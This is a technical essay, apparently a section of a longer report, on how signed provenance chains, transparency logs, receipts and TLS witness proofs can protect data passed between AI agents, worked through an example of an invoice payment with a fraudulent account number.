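While networks are still adopting signatures, a receiver might reasonably treat an announcement with a bad signature as worse than one with no signature, which makes deleting bad signatures attractive. Lepinski and Sriram therefore tell networks to pass bad signatures on, because removing them could lead neighbours to treat an invalid announcement as merely unsigned.

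A company that introduces provenance chains gradually will be tempted to accept data that has no chain. Suppose B rejects payment details with a broken chain but still applies its older, more lenient checks to details with no chain. An attacker with a broken chain can then avoid rejection by deleting it. B should therefore treat missing records at least as strictly as invalid ones. If some suppliers can't sign yet, the company can exempt them by name and require another check, such as a phone call to a number already on file.

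### Macaroons

With named recipients, every party needs a key that B recognises and has to know who comes next. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a construction that requires neither and takes less computation. A macaroon is an access credential for a web service, similar to a browser cookie. Anyone who holds it can use it and can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. Later holders cannot remove those caveats.

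The construction uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Without the key, nobody can compute the correct result. The service starts with a root key $K$ that only it knows and a public identifier, and each caveat adds one step:

$$
\mathrm{sig}_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad \mathrm{sig}_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{sig}_{i-1}, \mathrm{caveat}_i).
$$

Each signature in a macaroon is the HMAC key for the next one. The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. In one of the paper's examples, a storage service issues a macaroon for all its data. Its holder adds a caveat that limits access to blocks 100 to 500, then another that permits only reading. The next user receives $\mathrm{sig}_2$. To remove the read-only caveat, this user would have to present $\mathrm{sig}_1$, but can't calculate it from $\mathrm{sig}_2$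 because HMAC is one-way.

The invoice chain could use records in place of caveats. B would share the root key with G, and G would compute the first value over R0. E would extend it with R1 and A with R2. C would receive only the value after R2, so it could add R3 but couldn't go back and continue from R1. For the same reason, C could no longer delete S's warning.

To check a macaroon, the service starts from the root key $K$, recomputes every step and compares the last result with the signature it received. It needs the root key because the macaroon doesn't contain the intermediate values, so it can't start from a later step. But anyone with the root key can also compute a valid signature for any list of caveats. Birgisson and colleagues conclude that the service can't share the key widely, so in practice only the service that issued a macaroon can check it.

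That restriction matters more for provenance than for access. To check the records before summarising the text, A would need the root key, which would also let it rewrite the whole history. B couldn't use the chain to convince an auditor, because B holds the key and could have forged the chain.

Macaroons don't show who added a caveat either. This does little harm in access control, where a caveat can only take permissions away. But a provenance record, such as one of finance approving the account number, can make data look more trustworthy. Anyone holding the latest value could append such a record, so each record would still need its author's signature.

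Macaroons do offer a good way to attach a warning. A third-party caveat makes the credential valid only if another service confirms some condition. Here, S could require confirmation from the finance department:

1. S chooses a fresh key $r$. It encrypts $r$ and the condition "finance confirms this account number" so that only finance can read them.
2. S also encrypts $r$ with the current signature as the key, and adds both encrypted values as a caveat.
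3. Finance decrypts the condition, checks the account number, and issues a second macaroon that starts from $r$.
4. B recomputes the signatures of the first macaroon, uses the right one to decrypt $r$, and checks the second macaroon.

Whoever presents the two macaroons must also bind them together, for example by hashing their signatures into one value. Otherwise a dishonest service that received the confirmation could reuse it elsewhere. C can't delete the condition from the chain it received, and B doesn't pay unless finance answers.

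Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version, in which each holder passes on a newly made private key instead of an HMAC value. Outsiders can then verify the chain, but on the paper's test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one new RSA key pair took 54,000. (RSA is an older signature method, and keys for newer ones such as Ed25519, which Liu and Yu use, take far less time to make.)

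### Append-only signatures

Kiltz and colleagues had already studied this kind of construction in 2005. In their definition of an append-only signature, anyone who has a signature on a message with parts $(M_1, \dots, M_n)$ can compute a signature on $(M_1, \dots, M_n, M_{n+1})$ without the original signer's private key. It must be infeasible for a forger to sign any message that doesn't begin with one whose signature they already have.

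Their simplest scheme works with any ordinary digital signature. The original signer has a key pair $(sk_0, pk_0)$. Whoever adds part $M_i$ makes a fresh key pair $(sk_i, pk_i)$ and computes

$$
s_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_{i-1}}(M_i, pk_i).
$$

The full signature after $n$ parts is

$$
(pk_1, s_1, \ pk_2, s_2, \ \dots, \ pk_n, s_n, \ sk_n).
$$

The chain contains all the temporary public keys but only the last private key. To add a part, the next party signs it with $sk_n$, then replaces $sk_n$ with $sk_{n+1}$ in the chain.

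In the invoice chain, G signs R0 and $pk_1$ with its own key and gives E the temporary key $sk_1$. E signs R1 and $pk_2$ with $sk_1$ and gives A the key $sk_2$. A signs R2 with $sk_2$ and gives C the key $sk_3$. C signs R3 with $sk_3$ and gives B the key $sk_4$. B needs to know only G's public key in advance. It verifies the four signatures in order, then signs a test message with $sk_4$ and checks the signature with $pk_4$ to confirm that the two keys match.

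If an intruder intercepts the final message and deletes R3, the shortened chain is invalid because it should end with $sk_3$, which the message doesn't contain. Backward hash pointers don't provide this protection. C can't remove R2 either, since it would need $sk_2$. However, C can still send B exactly what it received from A, because it holds $sk_3$.

Kiltz and colleagues prove that the scheme is secure if the underlying signatures are. To shorten a chain, a forger must find a private key from its public key and the signatures made with it. Otherwise, the forger must produce a chain that differs from all known ones, and the first step that differs must contain a new signature under a private key the forger doesn't have.

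Anyone who holds a private key can use it. If A keeps $sk_2$ and later gives it to C, C can continue from R1 and remove A's record. Someone who copies $sk_2$ while E is sending it to A can do the same. The parties therefore have to delete old keys and encrypt their connections. Kiltz and colleagues acknowledge that their routing scheme doesn't withstand collusion between networks.

The scheme also hides who wrote each part. Kiltz and colleagues require that nobody can tell whether one party wrote the whole message or several parties extended it in turn. They consider this useful, and later work appears to have gone further in the same direction, judging by the title of a talk by Peters (2015), *History-Hiding Append-Only Signatures*. Provenance, however, requires knowing who wrote each part, so each part $M_i$ should be a complete record signed by its author. The outer chain then prevents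 removal, and the inner signature identifies the author.

For routing, Kiltz and colleagues found that each network should append the next network's number, not its own. Otherwise, a dishonest network could add any number of invented networks before itself. Each neighbour can check that the sender was the last recipient named, because the signature includes the next network's number. A network could still add a loop that starts and ends with itself, but others can easily see the loop.

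A party can also close a chain by appending a special end symbol, because verifiers reject any message with that symbol in the middle. If C does this after R3, no recipient can add to the request. Kiltz and colleagues use the same symbol to restrict who may extend a chain. The sender encrypts the extendable signature for a chosen group and attaches a closed copy that everyone can verify. In the invoice case, outsiders could then check the history but not add to it.

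### Logs on a single machine

Macaroons and append-only signatures protect data that moves from one party to the next. In a log, however, one machine writes all the records and may hold its signing key for years. Suppose an attacker breaks into gateway G at noon and wants to delete the records of the break-in, which are the newest ones.

Forward-secure signatures partly solve this. The machine regularly derives a new key from the current one with a one-way function, then deletes the old key. An attacker who steals the noon key can't forge records from the morning. But if each record is signed separately, the attacker can delete the last fifty records and their signatures, and the rest of the log remains valid.

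The forward-secure aggregate signatures of Ma and Tsudik close this gap by merging all the signatures into one. A simple version uses HMACs:

$$
k_{i+1} = H(k_i), \qquad a_i = H\big(a_{i-1}\,|\,\mathrm{HMAC}(k_i, R_i)\big).
$$

After each record, the machine stores only the new key $k_{i+1}$ and the new combined value $a_i$. It deletes the old key, the old combined value and the individual HMAC. If an attacker arrives after record 1,000 and wants to cut the log back to record 950, they need $a_{950}$ for the shorter log to verify. The machine has already deleted that value and the keys needed to recompute it.

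The attacker still has the current key and can add false records after the break-in. An old backup is also a danger because it may contain both a shorter log and the matching combined value. The verifier can detect a restored backup only if it knows roughly how long the log should be or regularly receives the latest combined value.

As with macaroons, whoever verifies the HMAC version needs the first secret key and could use it to forge the entire log. Public-key versions avoid this but require considerably more computation. Either kind would suit A's long-term memory, where one agent writes many notes over time, because someone who breaks in later could not secretly remove the note that shows when the false account number first arrived.

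### Why nothing prevents re-origination

All these methods protect an existing chain, but C can start a new one by copying the account number, deleting R0 to R2, and signing a root record with no parent and a depth of one.

No signature scheme can rule out the possibility that C copied a payment request from somebody else, deleted the earlier records and signed the request as a root record. B would receive identical bytes if C had written the request itself, so a program that accepts an original request must also accept the copied one. C chooses the time and the nonce, so those fields don't reveal the deletion either.

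The same argument applies to append-only signatures and macaroons. C can't shorten a chain that starts with G's key, but it can start a new chain with its own key. The new chain isn't forged, because C did sign the data. If C also claims in the chain to be the source, that claim is false, but cryptography can't check it.

B's only remaining defence is its list of accepted roots. The list can differ by type of data, so B can refuse C as a root for bank details but still accept it for other data, such as the time C made a request.

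How much an attacker gains from re-origination depends on how much B trusts the new root. If B trusts C no more than a public web page, the attacker gains nothing by replacing G's record with C's. Re-origination is dangerous when an agent reads untrusted content and is also trusted as a source. A company therefore shouldn't accept an agent as a root for bank details if that agent reads web pages or email.

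Re-origination also happens by accident, such as when an employee copies an account number from a document into an email, a program converts a file and saves the result without the file's provenance records, or an agent condenses its notes and signs them as its own. B can't distinguish any of these from an attack, so it has to reject them all.

This strictness also lets anyone who can delete records in transit prevent payments. Lepinski and Sriram describe the same possibility in BGPsec, where an attacker on a connection can alter valid announcements so that they fail validation. Paying late is usually better than paying a thief, but the company needs a way to recover, such as asking C for a fresh copy or having an employee confirm the details.

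### Content Credentials and lost metadata

Media files can easily lose their provenance records even without an attacker. Content Credentials are signed histories for images, video and documents. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose adopters include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*. Each provenance record, called a manifest, usually sits inside the file as metadata and contains a hash of the content. When someone edits a file with compatible software, the new manifest can refer to the manifests of the source files.

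Suppose the vendor sends its invoice as an image with a manifest. A messaging service then shrinks the image, compresses it again and saves a new file. If the software doesn't copy the metadata, the manifest disappears.

Copying the manifest isn't enough either, because the compressed image has different bytes and its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. To keep the chain intact, the service has to sign a new manifest that describes the compression and refers to the old one. This takes a signing key and more work than copying metadata.

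Two common ways to recover a lost manifest are watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is an identifier hidden in the image through changes too small for people to notice. A fingerprint is a short description computed from the image's visible features, and it stays similar after compression. The receiver uses either one to look up the manifest in a database. This works only if somebody stored the manifest there beforehand and the database is still available.

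Digimarc, a watermarking company, offers such a combination for AI agents. Help Net Security reports that its new server lets agents attach, verify and retrieve C2PA records through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The server issues a record only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the time of the request meet set criteria. Customers can add a watermark to help preserve the link when processing alters or removes the metadata. This description comes from the company, and its announcement includes no figures on how often recovery succeeds. Digimarc is starting with a small group of partners.

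Even a successful recovery proves less than an intact manifest. A useful watermark has to survive small changes such as compression and resizing, so it may also survive a change to one digit of an account number. If an attacker made that change in the vendor's image, B could retrieve the genuine manifest for a false invoice. A fingerprint could lead to the same mistake, because the edited image looks almost identical to the original.

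The content hash in the recovered manifest can't distinguish a forged copy from an honestly compressed one, because neither matches it. B should therefore use the watermark only to find the manifest. If the database also holds the original image, B can download it, check it against the hash and read the account number from the original. If the database holds only the manifest, B knows that a similar image once existed but not which account number it showed.

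Recovery is harder for text, which makes up most of the data that agents exchange. A photograph has millions of pixels in which to hide an identifier, but an account number has perhaps twenty characters, and changing any of them produces a different account. When A summarises an invoice image, the new text contains neither the image's watermark nor enough of its visible features to match a fingerprint.

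## What does a shared log add to a chain carried with the data?

The records behind a payment request reach B only through C, so B sees only what C passes on. If C drops the warning from the scanner S, S doesn't find out. If a thief signs a false summary with A's key, A's operator never sees that record. A shared log is one list of records that B, A's operator and the finance department can all read.

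The model for such logs comes from the web. A browser accepts a website's public key because a certificate authority has signed a certificate that links the key to the site's name. An attacker who breaks into an authority can get a certificate for somebody else's site, and the site's owner might never hear of it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed public logs of all such certificates. Browsers would reject certificates missing from the logs, and owners would watch the logs for certificates they hadn't requested, which would let them find false certificates but not prevent them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the protocol and noted that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

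For the invoice chain, the equivalent rule is that B accepts only logged records. A thief who has A's key and names the finance department's record V as a parent must then log the false summary. A's operator can spot a record that A never made, and finance can spot a summary of V that it doesn't recognize. This gives the simple linked list some protection against false parents without a co-signature, although B may pay before anyone notices.

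### The Merkle tree

A log's operator could link all entries in a single hash chain. To prove that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, however, the operator would have to send nearly a million hashes. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree instead, in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it. For an entry $d_i$ at the bottom of the tree (a leaf) and for a node with two children, the hashes are

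$$
a_i = H(\texttt{0x00}\,|\,d_i), \qquad \text{node} = H(\texttt{0x01}\,|\,\text{left}\,|\,\text{right}),
$$

where the bar joins values and the prefixes are single bytes. Without the prefixes, somebody could join the two child hashes under a node and present the resulting 64 bytes as a log entry. That entry would have the same hash as the node, so a valid proof would exist for an entry that nobody submitted.

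The tree can hold any number of entries. The left branch always takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries split into four and three. Anyone who knows the number of entries can therefore work out the tree's shape.

### An inclusion proof by hand

Suppose the log has eight entries, $d_0$ to $d_7$, and R2 is $d_5$. The operator computes eight leaf hashes and then

$$
\begin{aligned}
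b_{01} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|a_0|a_1), & b_{23} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|a_2|a_3), & b_{45} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|a_4|a_5), & b_{67} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|a_6|a_7),\\
c_{03} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|b_{01}|b_{23}), & c_{47} &= H(\texttt{0x01}|b_{45}|b_{67}), & r_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01}|c_{03}|c_{47}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top hash, $r_8$, is the root of the tree (not to be confused with a chain's root record). B already has R2 and $r_8$. The inclusion proof consists of the three hashes that B can't compute from R2, which are $a_4$, $b_{67}$ and $c_{03}$. B then works upwards:

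1. It hashes R2 with the leaf prefix to get $a_5$.
2. It joins $a_4$ and $a_5$ and hashes them to get $b_{45}$.
3. It joins $b_{45}$ and $b_{67}$ and hashes them to get $c_{47}$.
4. It joins $c_{03}$ and $c_{47}$, hashes them, and compares the result with $r_8$.

The entry's position determines which side each supplied hash goes on. Position 5 is 101 in binary. The digits are read from right to left, with a 1 putting the supplied hash on the left and a 0 putting it on the right, so the order here is left, right, left. This rule needs an adjustment near the right edge of an incomplete tree. If R2 were not in the log, the operator could make this calculation end at $r_8$ only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

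Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. If each hash is 32 bytes, a proof from a log of a million entries (about $2^{20}$) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A proof from a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Signed tree heads and consistency proofs

B can trust an inclusion proof only if it can trust the root it compares the proof with. The operator therefore signs each new root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a signed tree head. In the 2013 design by Laurie and colleagues, the log adds new entries in batches. Until the next batch, it returns a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed time. Browsers accept this promise because a visitor won't wait for the batch. B can usually wait for an inclusion proof, and it should, because finance can't find a record that isn't in the log yet.

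The operator could still change old entries and sign a new root. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one. Say the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was

$$
r_6 = H(\texttt{0x01}|c_{03}|b_{45}).
$$

The operator sends $b_{45}$, $b_{67}$ and $c_{03}$. An auditor who kept $r_6$ first recomputes it from $c_{03}$ and $b_{45}$, then uses the same two values and $b_{67}$ to compute $r_8$. If the operator had replaced R2 overnight, yesterday's root would require the old $b_{45}$ and today's root a new one, but the proof contains only one value for $b_{45}$. For a log of $n$ entries, such a proof has at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for a million entries. The operator also can't delete an entry without being detected, even for a good reason such as personal data in it.

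### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator doesn't have to rewrite anything if they keep two logs from the start. Suppose the operator works with the thief who has A's key. The log shown to B contains the false summary at position 5, while the log shown to finance and A's operator has a harmless record there. Both logs grow correctly, so every inclusion and consistency proof verifies. This is called a split view, and it defeats the log's main purpose because the people who would recognise the forgery never see it.

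The two versions of Certificate Transparency differ on how serious this is. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues wrote that users could efficiently detect a split view by comparing roots and consistency proofs. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove that the operator cheated. If the heads come from conflicting views and have different numbers of entries, the operator can't supply a consistency proof between them. But these checks require users to compare tree heads, and B and finance may never exchange theirs. The 2021 revision concedes that a log with inconsistent views can get around the auditing, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

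Witnesses make the comparison routine. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a protocol for agents' messages that carry log proofs, explains that a witness cosigns a tree head only if it is consistent with every head the witness saw before. B and finance can both refuse tree heads without the witness's signature. Once an honest witness has signed the version with the false summary, it won't sign the other one, so the operator can't get finance to accept that other version.

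A single witness could collude with the operator or go offline, so several are safer. If everyone requires signatures from $k$ of the same $n$ witnesses, any two valid tree heads share at least $2k-n$ signers. To maintain a split view, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses if four of five must sign, but only one if three of five must sign. However, the four-of-five rule prevents the log from publishing an acceptable head when two witnesses are offline.

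Witnesses don't check whether entries are true, and they don't stop an operator from showing finance yesterday's tree head. That head is genuine and consistent with today's, but the version of the log it covers doesn't include today's forgery. Finance should insist on recently signed heads and treat a log that has stopped updating as a warning sign.

### Receipts from a transparency service

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a general version of this idea as RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, call it SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. They wrote it for software, where a statement might list a program's components or report a malware scan. The architecture doesn't depend on the content, though, so the company could use it for the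 invoice. For R2, the steps would be as follows:

1. A signs R2, with A as the issuer and an identifier for the invoice as the subject. SCITT calls the result a signed statement.
2. A submits it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature against its list of accepted keys or authorities and applies its registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion.
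4. A attaches the receipt to R2 and sends both to C.

A can attach the receipt after signing because the format has a header that the signature doesn't cover. If the invoice is secret or very large, A can sign a hash of it, so the service never needs to receive the invoice itself.

The service has to log its own policy and its list of accepted authorities, so auditors can check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. The company could use the policy against re-origination. If the service refuses root records from C for bank details, C can't get a receipt for such a record, and B will reject the record without one.

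*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt format. COSE is a standard for signing data in CBOR, a compact binary format. A receipt for R2 contains the size of the tree, R2's position, the hashes of the inclusion proof, and the service's signature on the root. It should leave out the root, so that B has to compute it from R2 and the proof and then check the signature against the result. If the receipt included the root, a badly written program could verify the service's signature on it without checking that R2 and the proof produce that root.

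B can check the receipt offline because it needs only the service's public key. Birkholz and colleagues allow a receiver to check only the receipt and rely on the service to have verified the issuer's signature. For a payment, B should also check A's signature. Otherwise, B could accept a record that an intruder at the service registered in A's name without A's key.

The receipt can also help date R2 without relying on A's clock, since the service records when it added R2 to the log. This shows that R2 existed by then, but A may have signed it much earlier. Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may not appear in the order issuers signed them unless the registration policy guarantees it.

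A receipt doesn't cover anything that happened after the service issued it. S may since have registered a warning about the account number, or A may have registered a correction. B has to go online and request every statement with this invoice as its subject. Even then, a dishonest service could leave out the warning, because the Merkle tree has a short proof that an entry is present but none that an entry is absent. Steele and colleagues allow for other data structures that can prove absence, but define only the Certificate Transparency tree. To be certain, B needs a complete, current copy of the log, or somebody trustworthy who keeps one.

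Receipts also reveal how many entries are in the log, because each one includes the size of the tree. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only breach notices, where anyone who gets a receipt learns how many breaches came before. A vendor with a receipt from a log of the company's payments could count those payments in the same way.

Finally, if the service's own key leaks, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll the log back to a point before the leak and issue new receipts with a new key. This is an exception to the append-only rule, and an honest record registered after that point would presumably have to be registered again. B can depend less on any one service by requiring receipts from two services run by different organisations, because an issuer may register the same statement with several.

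### Rebuilding a call chain from log proofs

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies logs directly to AI agents. It extends Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, skills and public key. The agent signs an event for every action and adds it to a Merkle tree in a "Lineage Store". A separate "Proof Server" supplies the proofs. One of the sample events is the approval of an invoice.

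A downstream agent uses these parts to rebuild the series of calls that led to a request. In the invoice case, B would start with C's event:

1. B checks the signature on the event with the public key from C's agent card.
2. B gets a package from the Proof Server with the event, the signed tree heads, and the inclusion proofs. The server has checked these and signed the package.
3. B verifies the Proof Server's signature.
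4. B follows the event's pointer to the previous event, which is A's, and repeats the steps until it reaches the first event.

If a proof is missing or a signature doesn't match, B ends the interaction.

The paper illustrates the design with FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. Eleven events link five agents and six human approvals. The first event is an official's signed decision about which systems are in scope, and the agents may not start without it. One agent then collects an inventory, another runs security scans, and a third assembles the security plan. People approve each result, and the last event is the official decision to authorise the service. An outside assessor can trace the events back and check that the plan refers to the inventory and scans that people approved.

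This walk-through is the closest thing to an evaluation in the paper. Malkapuram and colleagues report no working system, measurements or simulated attacks. They argue that verification will scale because Merkle proofs grow with the logarithm of the number of entries. But that growth rate doesn't show how long B would wait for the Proof Server or how the design would cope with a hostile agent.

The worked example also doesn't use the tree. It computes each new root as

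$$
R_i = H(R_{i-1}\,|\,E_i),
$$

where $E_i$ is the latest event. This is an ordinary hash chain, which lacks the tree's short proofs, although with eleven events that makes no practical difference.

A more serious weakness is that the steps above depend heavily on the Proof Server. If B verifies only the server's signature, an intruder on the server can sign a package with worthless proofs. B should check the inclusion proofs itself, as the downstream agent does elsewhere in the paper. The package already contains everything B needs, and the check takes a few dozen hashes. The server also checks consistency across logs, which makes it a kind of witness, but B would be relying on only one witness.

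The standard event format is also closer to an action log than to a provenance chain. It has fields for the agent, the action, the time and the context, but none for a parent or the data the agent produced. The FedRAMP example adds pointers to earlier events and, for some steps, hashes of the results. B would need both the pointers and the hashes to trace the account number.

### False entries and missing entries

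If the company had logged R0 to R3, every receipt would have been valid and B would still have paid the attacker. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, not that the statement is true.

A log also omits anything that nobody submitted. An issuer can register some statements and keep others back, so Birkholz and colleagues advise receivers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Under that rule, parties must log the records they want B to accept, but they have no reason to log a record that would make B refuse, such as one showing that A also read a suspicious web page.

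The log helps B detect some re-origination. If C signs A's summary as its own without changing a byte, B can search the log for the content hash and find R2, which was registered earlier. C can avoid this by adding a space, because the new hash won't match any earlier entry even though the account number in the summary is the same.

### When a carried chain is enough

The table compares a chain that only travels with the data with one whose records the company also logs.

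| Problem | Carried chain alone | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| C drops S's warning | B misses it without named recipients or append-only signatures | B finds it if S logged it and B searches a complete copy |
| E signs two versions of R1 | Nobody notices unless the versions meet | Anyone who reads the log sees both |
| A thief signs with A's key | A's operator doesn't see the record | A's operator can find it, perhaps after the payment |
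| A signer writes a false time | B can't check it | Registration time limits how late the record can be |
| C re-originates the data | Only B's list of accepted roots helps | B may also find the earlier record if the bytes match |
| B has no connection | B can check everything in the chain | B can check receipts but not search for newer records |
| The data is confidential | Only the recipients see the records | Readers of the log may learn who did what, when and how often |

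A carried chain suits a short exchange between a few parties who know each other's keys, especially if the data is only useful for a few minutes. In that setting, naming recipients already stops C from removing records, and B doesn't have to wait for another service. A carried chain also suits a company whose agents work offline or handle data that outsiders shouldn't be able to count.

Logs are more useful when many organisations handle the data, when a dispute may come up months later, or when somebody has to notice a stolen key. They also suit files in shared folders and notes in an agent's memory, where the signer can't name the next reader. But if one company runs the agents, the log and all the witnesses, its administrators can still show an outside auditor a false history. To protect the auditor against this, at least some of the witnesses have to belong to someone outside the company.

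The payments company can combine the two. C sends the records with their receipts, and B checks them offline for routine payments. When a request changes a vendor's account number, B also searches the log for warnings and holds the payment for a day, so finance has time to find any record it doesn't recognise.

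## What does a complete chain prove about where an input came from?

Once B has checked every signature, hash and pointer from R3 back to R0, it knows that holders of these four keys signed statements about these bytes in this order. Even this conclusion assumes that the keys are secret and that the registry links each key to the right name. Liu and Yu also count the verifier among the trusted parts of the system, because faulty checking code can accept invalid evidence.

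The order of the records shows that E had the hash of R0 when it signed R1, but not that E read the page or that the extracted text came from it. The word "extract" in R1 is E's own description of what it did. If the extraction program always gives the same output for the same page, B can get a copy of the page, run the program and compare the results. Otherwise B has to trust E's description.

### What does not follow

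As the invoice case shows, a valid chain doesn't prove that the content is true or harmless. It also doesn't prove that a signer wrote what it signed. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard for signing web requests and responses, warns that an attacker can capture somebody else's message and add a second signature with the attacker's own key. That signature can be valid even though the attacker wrote none of the message.

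B also can't conclude that the chain contains everything relevant. In Ghosh's protocol, the sending agent chooses which log records to disclose, so a receiver can confirm that an event happened but can't confirm that another didn't. Ghosh also says the protocol doesn't guarantee that a recorded fact still holds, so R0 stays valid after the vendor repairs its page, at least until it expires.

### Four kinds of evidence for a root record

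R1, R2 and R3 each have a parent that B can inspect, but R0 has none. If R0 names the wrong source, every later record builds on the mistake and every check still succeeds.

Most web pages arrive without a signature from their publisher, so somebody else usually has to vouch for them. G fetches the page over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, but TLS protects only a single connection. Backman and colleagues point out that a website may be reached through several connections, for example when a gateway in front of the site decrypts the traffic and passes it on. G can therefore verify that a machine with a certificate for the vendor's name sent the page, but not that the same machine produced it.

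R0 could rest on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence for R0 | What B has to trust | What B learns if that trust is justified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent, including its language model | The agent opened this page |
| A fetch recorded by a gateway | The gateway's software and operator, and the certificate authorities | The vendor's site sent the gateway these bytes |
| The publisher's signature | The publisher's key and whatever decides what it signs | The publisher's system released these bytes |
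| A proof of the TLS session | A witness who took part in the session, and the certificate authorities | The vendor's site sent these bytes, even if the gateway is dishonest |

The agent's own report is the weakest, because a lying agent that has a key can sign the lie.

A gateway is better for recording fetches because the model doesn't control it. Ghosh's protocol lets an agent claim that it reached a particular host, but the receiver treats this as proven only if another party recorded an actual connection. A record of an attempt isn't enough, since the attempt may have failed. The claim also covers only the host, not which page came back. R0 goes further by including the page's hash.

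The address can be ambiguous too. In Ghosh's example, `http://a.example\@b.example/`, a browser and a general-purpose address parser find different hosts. If G recorded one host and connected to the other, R0 would name the wrong source even though its signature was valid. Ghosh's verifier does not accept such an address as proof. G should also record the host it finally connected to, since a website can redirect a request to another host.

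### A publisher's signature

If the vendor signs its own page, B no longer has to trust G about the content. To sign a response under the standard by Backman and colleagues, the server chooses some parts of it, writes each on its own line, and signs the resulting text. For the invoice page, the text might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E9q...:
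"@authority";req: vendor.example
"@path";req: /invoices/4711
"@signature-params": (...);created=1790000000;keyid="vendor-1"
```

The lines marked `req` come from G's request. They tie the page to the address G requested, so nobody can pass off a signed response for invoice 4711 as the response for invoice 4712.

The signed text contains only a hash of the page, so Backman and colleagues stress that the receiver has to check the page against that hash as well as verify the signature. G therefore has to keep the page exactly as it arrived.

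The standard also allows HMAC signatures, but these are useless as root evidence here. G would need the vendor's secret key to check them, and could then use that key to sign any page itself.

Content Credentials, the signed histories for media files, can serve the same purpose when the vendor sends its invoice as an image or document, as long as no software strips them in transit.

Whether any of this would have stopped the wrong payment depends on where the vendor keeps its key. A web server that signs every response would have signed the false account number too, because the attacker had changed the page on that server. If the accounts department had signed each invoice on a separate machine before uploading it, the attacker could have altered the invoice but couldn't have signed the altered version with the vendor's key.

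### Why a saved TLS session convinces nobody else

Few publishers sign their pages, but TLS is almost everywhere, so it would be convenient if G could save its TLS session and give it to B as proof. This doesn't work, for the following reason:

1. G and the vendor's server exchange fresh public values. The server signs its value with the private key that belongs to its certificate, so G knows that it has reached the right site.
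2. Both sides compute the same secret from these values and derive the same session keys from it.
3. The server sends the page with a tag, $\mathrm{MAC}(k, x_0)$, where $k$ is one of those keys. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a value computed with a secret key, such as an HMAC.
4. G recomputes the tag and gets the same value. Only G and the server have $k$, and G knows that it didn't make the tag itself, so the server must have made it.
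5. G gives B the page, the tag and the key. B recomputes the tag and also gets the same value. However, G could have computed $\mathrm{MAC}(k, x_0')$ for any other page $x_0'$, and B's check would have succeeded just as well.

The server signs only once, in the first step, before it has sent any of the page. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session that someone ran alone to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited.

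Adding more cryptography afterwards doesn't help. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) considers a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. G could prove that the encrypted session decrypts to this page and that every tag is correct, but both statements would also be true of a session G had made up, because G had the keys.

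### Putting a witness in the session

DECO withholds part of the key from G until G can no longer change its account of the session. A second party, N, joins the session, and the two act together as a single TLS client.

The key exchange uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a fixed point $g$ by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The server picks a secret $s_S$ and sends $Y_S = s_S\,g$. N picks $s_N$ and gives $s_N\,g$ to G, which picks $s_G$ and sends the server the sum of both parts:

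$$
Y = s_G\,g + s_N\,g.
$$

The server follows the normal protocol and computes the secret

$$
Z = s_S\,Y = s_G\,Y_S + s_N\,Y_S.
$$

G can compute only the first term and N only the second, so neither knows $Z$. They then derive the session keys through secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. For one of the paper's two types of encryption, the server has the MAC key $k = k_G + k_N$, while G has only $k_G$ and N only $k_N$. G does get the encryption key, so it can read the page.

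N helps G compute the tag for its request. When the response arrives, G sends N the encrypted bytes, and N reveals $k_N$ only after receiving them. G could then forge tags, but N already has a copy of the session. G can now show N the whole page or selected parts of it, and N can check that they match the copy.

The server handles the connection like any other and needs no new software. In Zhang and colleagues' tests over a long-distance network, the joint handshake took 2.85 seconds and the joint query 2.52 seconds. The proofs for their example applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

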